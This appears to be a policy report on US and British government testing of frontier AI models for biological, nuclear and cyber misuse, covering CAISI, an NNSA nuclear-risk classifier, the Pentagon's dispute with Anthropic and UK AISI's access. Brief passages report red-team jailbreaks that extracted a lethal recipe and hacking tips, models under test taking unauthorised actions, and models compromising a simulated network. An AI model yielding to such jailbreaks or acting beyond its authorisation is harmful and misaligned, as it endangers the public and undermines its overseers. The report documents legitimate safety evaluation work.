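NIST's list of AI news, as of mid-November 2026, gives a fair picture of CAISI's public work. In 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and worked with UK AISI. It agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that the government buys, and to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit. After its second renaming, it published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. None of the listed items mentions biology.

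That silence is weak evidence, because the administration reportedly restricted what CAISI could publish. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an order to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. The order seems to have had exceptions, since CAISI's web page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, about a week after Hsiao's article. If officials held back reports on American models while allowing some on Chinese ones, CAISI's public record would look much the same whether or not it was testing American models for biological misuse.

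Developers' documents are more informative, since the reported order concerned CAISI's publications and not theirs. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI was contributing less than UK AISI to improving safeguards, although developers might leave out findings that the US government wanted to keep private.

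Other evidence suggests that biological testing continued at some level into mid-2026. Anthropic's earlier system cards show that CAISI tested at least some of the company's models for biological risk after June 2025. In 2026 CAISI also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, the test of dangerous chemistry knowledge, so it had not stopped working on weapons-related misuse in favour of hacking. Outsiders cannot observe whether biological testing grew or shrank, or how good CAISI's access was for any particular biological test.

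In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. Without the reports, Congress may not know how much biological testing takes place, which would make it harder to notice when there is too little.

### Money, staff and influence

Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes its regular $10 million and part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI, even with the loan included, and more than three times as many staff. But CAISI's staff include some highly regarded people, such as Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment.

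Its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements but resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then became acting director. An office that depends on voluntary cooperation suffers more than most from such turnover, because companies have to trust the people who see their unreleased models and unfinished safeguards.

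Control of the centre was also moving towards the White House. In about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to Reuters, which cited the news website The Information. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

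Critics told the Associated Press that political control could lead officials to alter or suppress findings in deference to the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The second view has some merit, because CAISI had not had much influence while it was further from the White House. When the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the evaluations had little effect on it.

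The move could still be bad for biological testing. Cairncross, one of the two supervisors, is responsible for cybersecurity, and neither supervisor's main job is biosecurity. If CAISI had to choose between a hacking test and a biological one, Cairncross would have an obvious reason to prefer the hacking test.

### CAISI's legal status and the bills before Congress

No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so Lutnick could rename it and change its priorities by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same. The law also does not oblige developers or other agencies to act on its findings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that when Lutnick renamed the center in 2025, Brad Carson, the advocacy group's president, welcomed its focus on security but said that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and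 authority. By the summer of 2026, two proposals in the House of Representatives were intended to do so.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. The House science committee considered the bill in late June. Some members wanted to authorise far more, but a procedural rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill would also commission a study of whether CAISI needs further powers and whether it should move out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to become a separate agency within the department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do something similar to its current work, but "a little bit better".

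The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million, take CAISI out of NIST, and have CAISI license independent organisations to audit AI models. The largest developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override state AI laws, a provision most Democrats found too sweeping. By July the bill had almost no chance of passing whole, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

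Neither proposal appears to have taken effect by late 2026. In November the Associated Press still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million a year. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The modest bill would help biological testing mainly by making CAISI more likely to survive. A later administration could not abolish the office without Congress, and good specialists might be more willing to join if it is likely to exist in five years. But the bill would not require developers to submit models or require CAISI to run biological tests on them, so it would protect the testing itself less than it protects the agreement and the office.

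### Panjabi's triggers and the case for voluntary testing

Raj Panjabi, a doctor who led biosecurity in Biden's White House, thinks the missing element is an advance decision about which evidence should lead to which action. His model is the response to a 2023 alert, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the sign of a possible pandemic would be sustained transmission between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and did not escalate. The agreed trigger protected them both from overreacting and from ignoring a real emergency.

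He proposes three such triggers for AI and biology and pairs each with an action:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. This calls for independent evaluators to attack models before release, instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated genetic sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools.
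- Evidence shows that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for more screening by DNA suppliers, by laboratories that people operate remotely, and by makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers.

Panjabi deliberately leaves out cases in which a model only answers a dangerous question. A person with a written protocol still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Panjabi argues that AI has not yet removed those barriers, and he wants to know when they start to weaken. He criticizes the White House Accord for leaving companies largely free to decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He also points to Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of biological misuse of its models, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but banning them doesn't show how much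 help the model could have given.

The argument for deciding in advance is persuasive, but his triggers are less precise than the one he used in 2023. Epidemiologists have established ways to investigate whether a virus is spreading between people, but there is no agreed measure of "greatly reduced" experience, and measuring it would take controlled experiments with novices. Some of his actions also have to come before the trigger. For example, independent testing before release is one of the main ways to discover that a novice can now do expert work, so it makes no sense to wait for that discovery before starting the tests. A usable version would name an experiment, a result that counts as meeting the trigger, and an official who must then act.

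There is still a serious case for keeping the testing voluntary. NIST says it drafted the May 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid change, and AI tests do go out of date quickly. If a law had made the 2024 question sets the standard, testers would now have to spend time on questions that reveal little about current models. Developers may also provide more voluntarily than a law would require. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for UK AISI, whereas a company complying with a statute might supply only the minimum. Finally, an office as small as CAISI could hardly test every major model by a legal deadline. Without more money, a mandatory system would either delay releases or approve models after superficial testing.

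These arguments support voluntary access better than they support leaving the response undecided. The Mythos and Fable episode shows that the US government will compel developers when it is alarmed enough, whatever it says about voluntary testing, and that it improvises when there are no agreed triggers for restrictions. Developers might even prefer to know beforehand which biological result would lead to restrictions, and they could accept such triggers in a voluntary agreement without waiting for Congress.

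The administration has an opportunity to set new priorities. In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to the risks of advanced AI, and that its remit includes biosecurity and cybersecurity. Its recommendations are due in early 2027, unless the administration extends the deadline.

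## The nuclear safeguards partnership and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Like CAISI, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Anthropic's Claude models for weapons risks. From April 2024 the NNSA, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, examined whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither issue involved nuclear misuse, so the dispute tested whether narrow cooperation can survive a disagreement about something else.

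### Testing Claude on nuclear weapons

As with biology, the government held restricted knowledge that the developer lacked, and Anthropic said it worked with NNSA because nuclear information is sensitive. Marina Favaro, who oversees national-security partnerships at the company, told WIRED that Anthropic put one of its leading models in a Top Secret environment, where NNSA tested it and its successors and gave the company feedback. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* quotes her account.

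The partnership may also have had a broader purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes it as a search for safe ways to deploy Claude in top-secret settings. If so, the testing was never entirely separate from the government's own use of Claude, and an order to stop using Claude could also stop the testing.

### From a list of warning signs to a classifier

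After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and the staff used it to build a classifier.

Anthropic writes that checking the classifier was harder because NNSA had to protect its secrets and the company had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier. They then repeated the process.

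Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025. In preliminary testing it caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly, which the announcement rounded to 96 per cent.

### Why the accuracy figure says little

Those figures give the rough make-up of the test. The only errors were dangerous prompts that the classifier missed, so if *p* is the share of dangerous prompts in the test, then 0.052 × *p* = 0.038, and *p* is about 0.73. Of the 300 prompts, about 220 would have been dangerous and 80 harmless. The dangerous share of real traffic is far smaller, because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or somebody following the news.

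Suppose a classifier screens a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. A program that labelled every conversation harmless would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but would miss all 100 dangerous ones. The table shows how a classifier that catches 94.8 per cent of the dangerous conversations would perform at different false-alarm rates.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous ones caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Overall accuracy |
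|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 99.0% |
| 3.7% | 95 | 36,996 | 0.3% | 96.3% |

At 3.7 per cent, the overall accuracy is almost exactly what Anthropic reported, but only about one alarm in 390 is real. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work.

Anthropic's test produced no false alarms, but it included only 80 harmless prompts, too few to rule this out. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent, the testers would have needed about 3,000.

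The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Adding a second automated check is a sensible response to the base-rate problem, since it can discard most false alarms before a person looks at them. But Anthropic did not publish the number of alarms or the share that were false.

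In Anthropic's published example of a success, its own testers sent Claude deliberately alarming questions without knowing the classifier was running, and the classifier caught them. This is better evidence than a set of prompts written to check the classifier, though it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a weapons scientist trying to disguise a question.

### Doubts about the partnership

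Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, has questioned whether the classifier is useful and whether it is wise to give AI companies access to sensitive nuclear data.

There are good reasons to doubt its value. If a model was never trained on secret weapons data, it may fail to help with a bomb only because it lacks the information, and the next model may be able to work out more. NNSA also had to leave out of its list anything Anthropic's staff were not allowed to see, which may include the most telling signs. The hardest part of making a bomb is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply.

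Anthropic argues that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are very high, and that a model which refuses everything nuclear would be useless to engineering students. Telling dangerous conversations from harmless ones takes knowledge that only the government has. This argument is persuasive within limits. The harm a classifier might prevent outweighs the resources it requires, and it can be useful against amateurs even if it misses some experts.

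The worry about data is weaker for this project than for such partnerships in general. NNSA did its testing in a secure government environment and chose which warning signs to list for Anthropic, so the company does not appear to have received weapons secrets. But if such partnerships multiply, each one would give another company a better idea of what the government considers dangerous, and an attacker who obtained a leaked list would know what to avoid mentioning.

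### The break with the Pentagon

The dispute began with a contract worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI received deals worth up to the same amount. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes Anthropic's court petition, which says that by September the Pentagon was insisting that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

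Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion for its account of what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept that language. Amodei refused on 26 February.

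About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but gave them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. He made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

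Hegseth first wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which went much further than the formal letter. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department). He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition.

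### The reasons on each side

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* gives a different reason for each refusal. The company thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons without human involvement and would endanger soldiers and civilians if used this way. It regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

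The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that had its own views on which missions were acceptable. Its lawyer told the appeals court that Anthropic might add red lines later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that doesn't trust a model can simply stop buying it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the restrictions as much broader than Anthropic does. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he said on CNBC in November 2026 that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. It also reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. That continued use fits badly with the idea that Claude was an immediate danger, though an army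 can't replace its software in the middle of a war.

The Pentagon had a reasonable interest in avoiding dependence on Anthropic. Ending its own contract would not have been enough, because its contractors also used Claude in their work for the department. But it could have told those contractors to switch suppliers without treating Anthropic, an American company, like a hostile foreign one.

### Two courts, two answers

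The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one of them. She found that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin also found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation".

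On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, whatever the company's motives. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

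The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

That reasoning matters for cooperation on misuse because safeguards against nuclear and biological weapons are also restrictions a developer builds into its product. The government is unlikely to punish a company for safeguards it helped design. But a developer that adds a safeguard on its own initiative now has more reason to worry about being punished if a military office later wants the blocked function.

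Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. In the meantime, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force for Pentagon work. It does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

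### What became of the nuclear work

The dispute reached NNSA within a week. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as Trump had directed. The review covered everything, so the nuclear partnership's purpose had not exempted it in advance. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to the testing, and it remains unclear whether the review ended it.

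The work could plausibly have continued. Anthropic could keep its contracts with agencies outside the Pentagon during the litigation. An administration official also told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and gave the Energy Department as an example (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). But the official was talking about protecting the electricity grid, not about nuclear misuse.

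Anthropic's system cards for 2026 don't settle the matter. The table shows what appears in the contents lists of three of them.

| System card | Heading on nuclear risk | Government testers named in headings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Yes, with radiological risk | CAISI and UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | No | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | No | UK AISI |

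NNSA does not appear in any of the headings, including those of the February card, which Anthropic published before the break, so its absence from later headings is not evidence that the partnership ended. The nuclear heading disappeared after the break, but Anthropic had also adopted a new version of its safety policy in February. In the April card, the first written under that policy, Anthropic assesses weapons risks under chemical and biological headings only, so the new policy explains the change at least as well as the dispute does.

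Anthropic built the classifier and runs it on its own traffic, so, unlike with the testing, it doesn't need NNSA's permission to continue. The Pentagon's designation doesn't require Anthropic to switch the classifier off either. Whether it was still running in late 2026 is unconfirmed. In 2025 Anthropic called it an experimental addition that covered only part of Claude's traffic, so the company could also have dropped or replaced it for ordinary technical reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic listed new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects, but that list doesn't settle the question because the nuclear classifier dated from the year before.

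Without NNSA's involvement, a classifier would probably lose its usefulness slowly. The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, so NNSA's warning signs should stay useful for longer than a set of hacking tests. The ways people disguise their questions change much faster, but Anthropic can study those by itself. It needs NNSA to keep testing whether a more capable model has started giving answers that only someone with a clearance would recognise as dangerous.

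Anthropic had also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If they adopted it, NNSA's knowledge would remain in use even if the agency never worked with Anthropic again.

### Government testing of Mythos during the ban

The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the ban. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its system card, outside groups, "including government organizations", tested the model for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's staff first received an early version on 24 February, three days before Trump's order, so most of the outside testing must have taken place under the ban.

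The card doesn't name the government organisations. CAISI was probably one of them, since it had renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic by May, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems. The phrase could also refer to British testers. In July, Quartz (2026) still listed Anthropic among the developers whose unreleased models CAISI tests, with chemical and biological weapons among the main concerns. This is firmer evidence that CAISI's work with the company continued.

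Michael told a conference that Anthropic, which the administration had blacklisted, would not be a vendor to the Pentagon, but that the whole government had to look at what Mythos could do. MeriTalk reports that he called this "a different category", meaning the use of such models to learn what they can do and what defences the country needs. Another official told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model.

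It makes sense to treat testing a model separately from buying it. A government that distrusts a developer has more reason to test its models, and testing them doesn't make soldiers dependent on them. If officials consistently kept the two separate, they would protect misuse testing, including NNSA's, from almost any commercial dispute.

But they did not keep the two apart for long. Michael also said that agencies would use Mythos to find and patch their own vulnerabilities, which is ordinary use of a product. Around the same time, the White House and Anthropic were negotiating how agencies might get access to it. Mythos therefore got special treatment at least partly because officials wanted to use its capabilities. A test that only warns of a danger, as NNSA's did, is less immediately useful to an agency, so the officials who defended access to Mythos might not work as hard to protect such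 a test.

### The removal of Collin Burns

The dispute also affected who could run the testing. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his post as CAISI director within days in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. But a Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided "to move in a different direction" and picked Chris Fall, a scientist who served in the first Trump administration.

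The department gave no reason for changing its mind, so these accounts are compatible. If the Post is right, officials were willing to let CAISI test Anthropic's models but did not want a former Anthropic employee to lead the center.

There is a reasonable case for caution, since a director who has recently left a developer may go easy on it or hold a grudge. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and there is no report that anyone objected to that. Few people know how to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them learned at a handful of companies. If a quarrel with one company disqualifies its former staff, CAISI will find it harder to hire people who can judge whether a test of that company's models is sound.

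## Britain's access to unreleased models

Britain had no dispute with Anthropic like the Pentagon's. UK AISI wanted to test the company's new models, and Anthropic said it wanted to widen access to them. Even so, in September 2026 the institute did not get access to one of the most capable models. The most likely reason is that the US government, which was not a party to the arrangement, wanted to see new models first.

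### How Britain got its access

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. According to TIME, they agreed to let a British team test their newest models before release, the first such agreement between a government and the leading developers. Six months later Sunak turned the team into an institute with £100 million of public money.

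Nothing obliged the companies to keep this promise, and in 2024 there were complaints that access was patchy. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, only some of them before release. It rarely published results or said whether a company had acted on them.

Later agreements put more of the relationship in writing. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, though the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents this as a deal about economic opportunities. Google DeepMind has since signed a research memorandum. The government listed chemical and biological weapons first among the renamed institute's areas of work and explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the work itself would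 not change.

None of these documents gives UK AISI the power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change that.

Relying on developers' goodwill worked fairly well for three years. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that the institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, including some open-source ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, testers sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. They also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

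In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every leading model from Western companies, and that only the United States had anything similar (Sandle). Four weeks later Anthropic released a model that the institute had not seen.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government had already begun to control who could use the most advanced American models. In June 2026 it imposed export restrictions that barred foreign nationals, including those working for American AI companies, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report in Russian, says that officials acted after discovering a jailbreak. Anthropic took the models off the global market for several weeks. The European Commission warned that such measures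 should not discriminate against partners.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow but complied. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the US government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered US officials more early access. The US government therefore ended up with better access, while foreign governments learned that they could lose theirs.

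About two weeks after the export order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

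In his executive order that month, Trump had promised a voluntary process and ruled out a licensing regime. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told reporters no such process existed yet. By August, two unnamed people had told CNBC that the White House decided which organisations got early access to both companies' models. The White House maintained that taking part was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

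At first these controls did not shut out the British testers. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review, but UK AISI still tested it, according to eWeek. A model could therefore be off limits to foreign customers and still available to a foreign government's evaluators.

Over the summer, UK AISI reported that models under test had taken actions its staff had not authorised. Anthropic acknowledged failures in its own security controls and in the models' behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

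### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved American organisations, without British testing. According to ITPro, this was the first time UK AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The missed evaluation matters to anyone interested in biological misuse, because Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity. British testers could use Fable 5.1, the version for general use, like any other customer, but its added safeguards would hide much of what the underlying model can do.

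Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

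The reason is not documented. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, whose source in the British government said that some officials suspected an American request but could not confirm it. Later stories are more definite. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) both state that the White House's intervention led Anthropic to withhold the model. Both were summarising the Telegraph, so neither independently confirms the claim. Butcher also dates the White House order to September, which is too late to explain why nobody in Britain had tested a model released on 1 September. Either the order came earlier than he reports or something else kept the model from the institute.

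Anthropic's pause of outside cyber evaluations could explain why the institute ran no hacking tests on Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't explain well why the model was withheld from biological testers too. The restriction to American customers doesn't explain much either, since a similar restriction on Mythos 5 had not stopped British testing. American pressure fits the evidence best, especially as Anthropic said it was coordinating access with the US government. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court and had already had two models pulled from the market that summer, so it had good reason to avoid another dispute, even over a request it was free to refuse.

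UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, as both de Zoete and the Cabinet Office said on the record. The British government used this test to play down the loss of Mythos 5.1. When Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the loss in Parliament, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, spoke only in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. But the Financial Times reported that in August the Cabinet Office had privately ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain.

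### The request to test in America first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was also helping to manage CAISI. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This is reasonably strong evidence that the request was made, though no official on either side had described it publicly.

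The senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This concern is sensible because, if a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the government has good reason to fix its own computers before more people learn what the model can do. The official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies", and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

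That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's testing of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with both, which is possible. Britain can still test before release under a rule that the US goes first if the American review is quick. But the time before a launch is short, and the American review could use up most of it. If a developer sets aside 30 days for government testing and the American review takes 25, British testers get five days unless the developer delays the launch. They would have little time to get past a set of safeguards, let alone test them again after the developer repairs them.

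enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, says the request made the companies choose between cutting off a well-resourced tester and displeasing the White House. The British government could do little to penalize them for cutting off its access, while the US government had shown in June that it could seriously harm companies that displeased the White House.

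Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is confirmed to have missed, but it may have missed others. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the White House request as covering these models. Other accounts refer only to new models in general, and neither company has said whether British testers had access to any of the three.

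### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

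This time a British minister, Narayan, confirmed the outcome, announcing the next day that Britain had been working with the US government to keep the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III at which ministers had talked to technology executives. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

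Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access came back after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. If American pressure did keep that model from the institute, the interruption was more than twice as long as the usual figure and started before the public knew of any request.

The reversal left developers free to share their models with Britain, but they could still refuse, as they could before September. No public text sets out what Washington agreed to, so outsiders can't tell whether it gave up the right to test first or only promised to be quicker.

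Results published on 1 December show that the institute was still working with OpenAI. UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra and two older OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of their target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A fault in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, and no human defenders were watching.

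The models had their safeguards switched off, so the institute had much better access than an ordinary customer gets. But the report doesn't show that the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. The report also concerns hacking, and there is no comparable public evidence about biology, partly because UK AISI has often kept its biological findings private. Outsiders can't tell how much biological testing Britain lost in September or whether that testing has fully resumed.

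The findings led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments and to treat any from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Pre-release testing can therefore be useful to a government even when the developer changes nothing.

### Money and a warning to the prime minister

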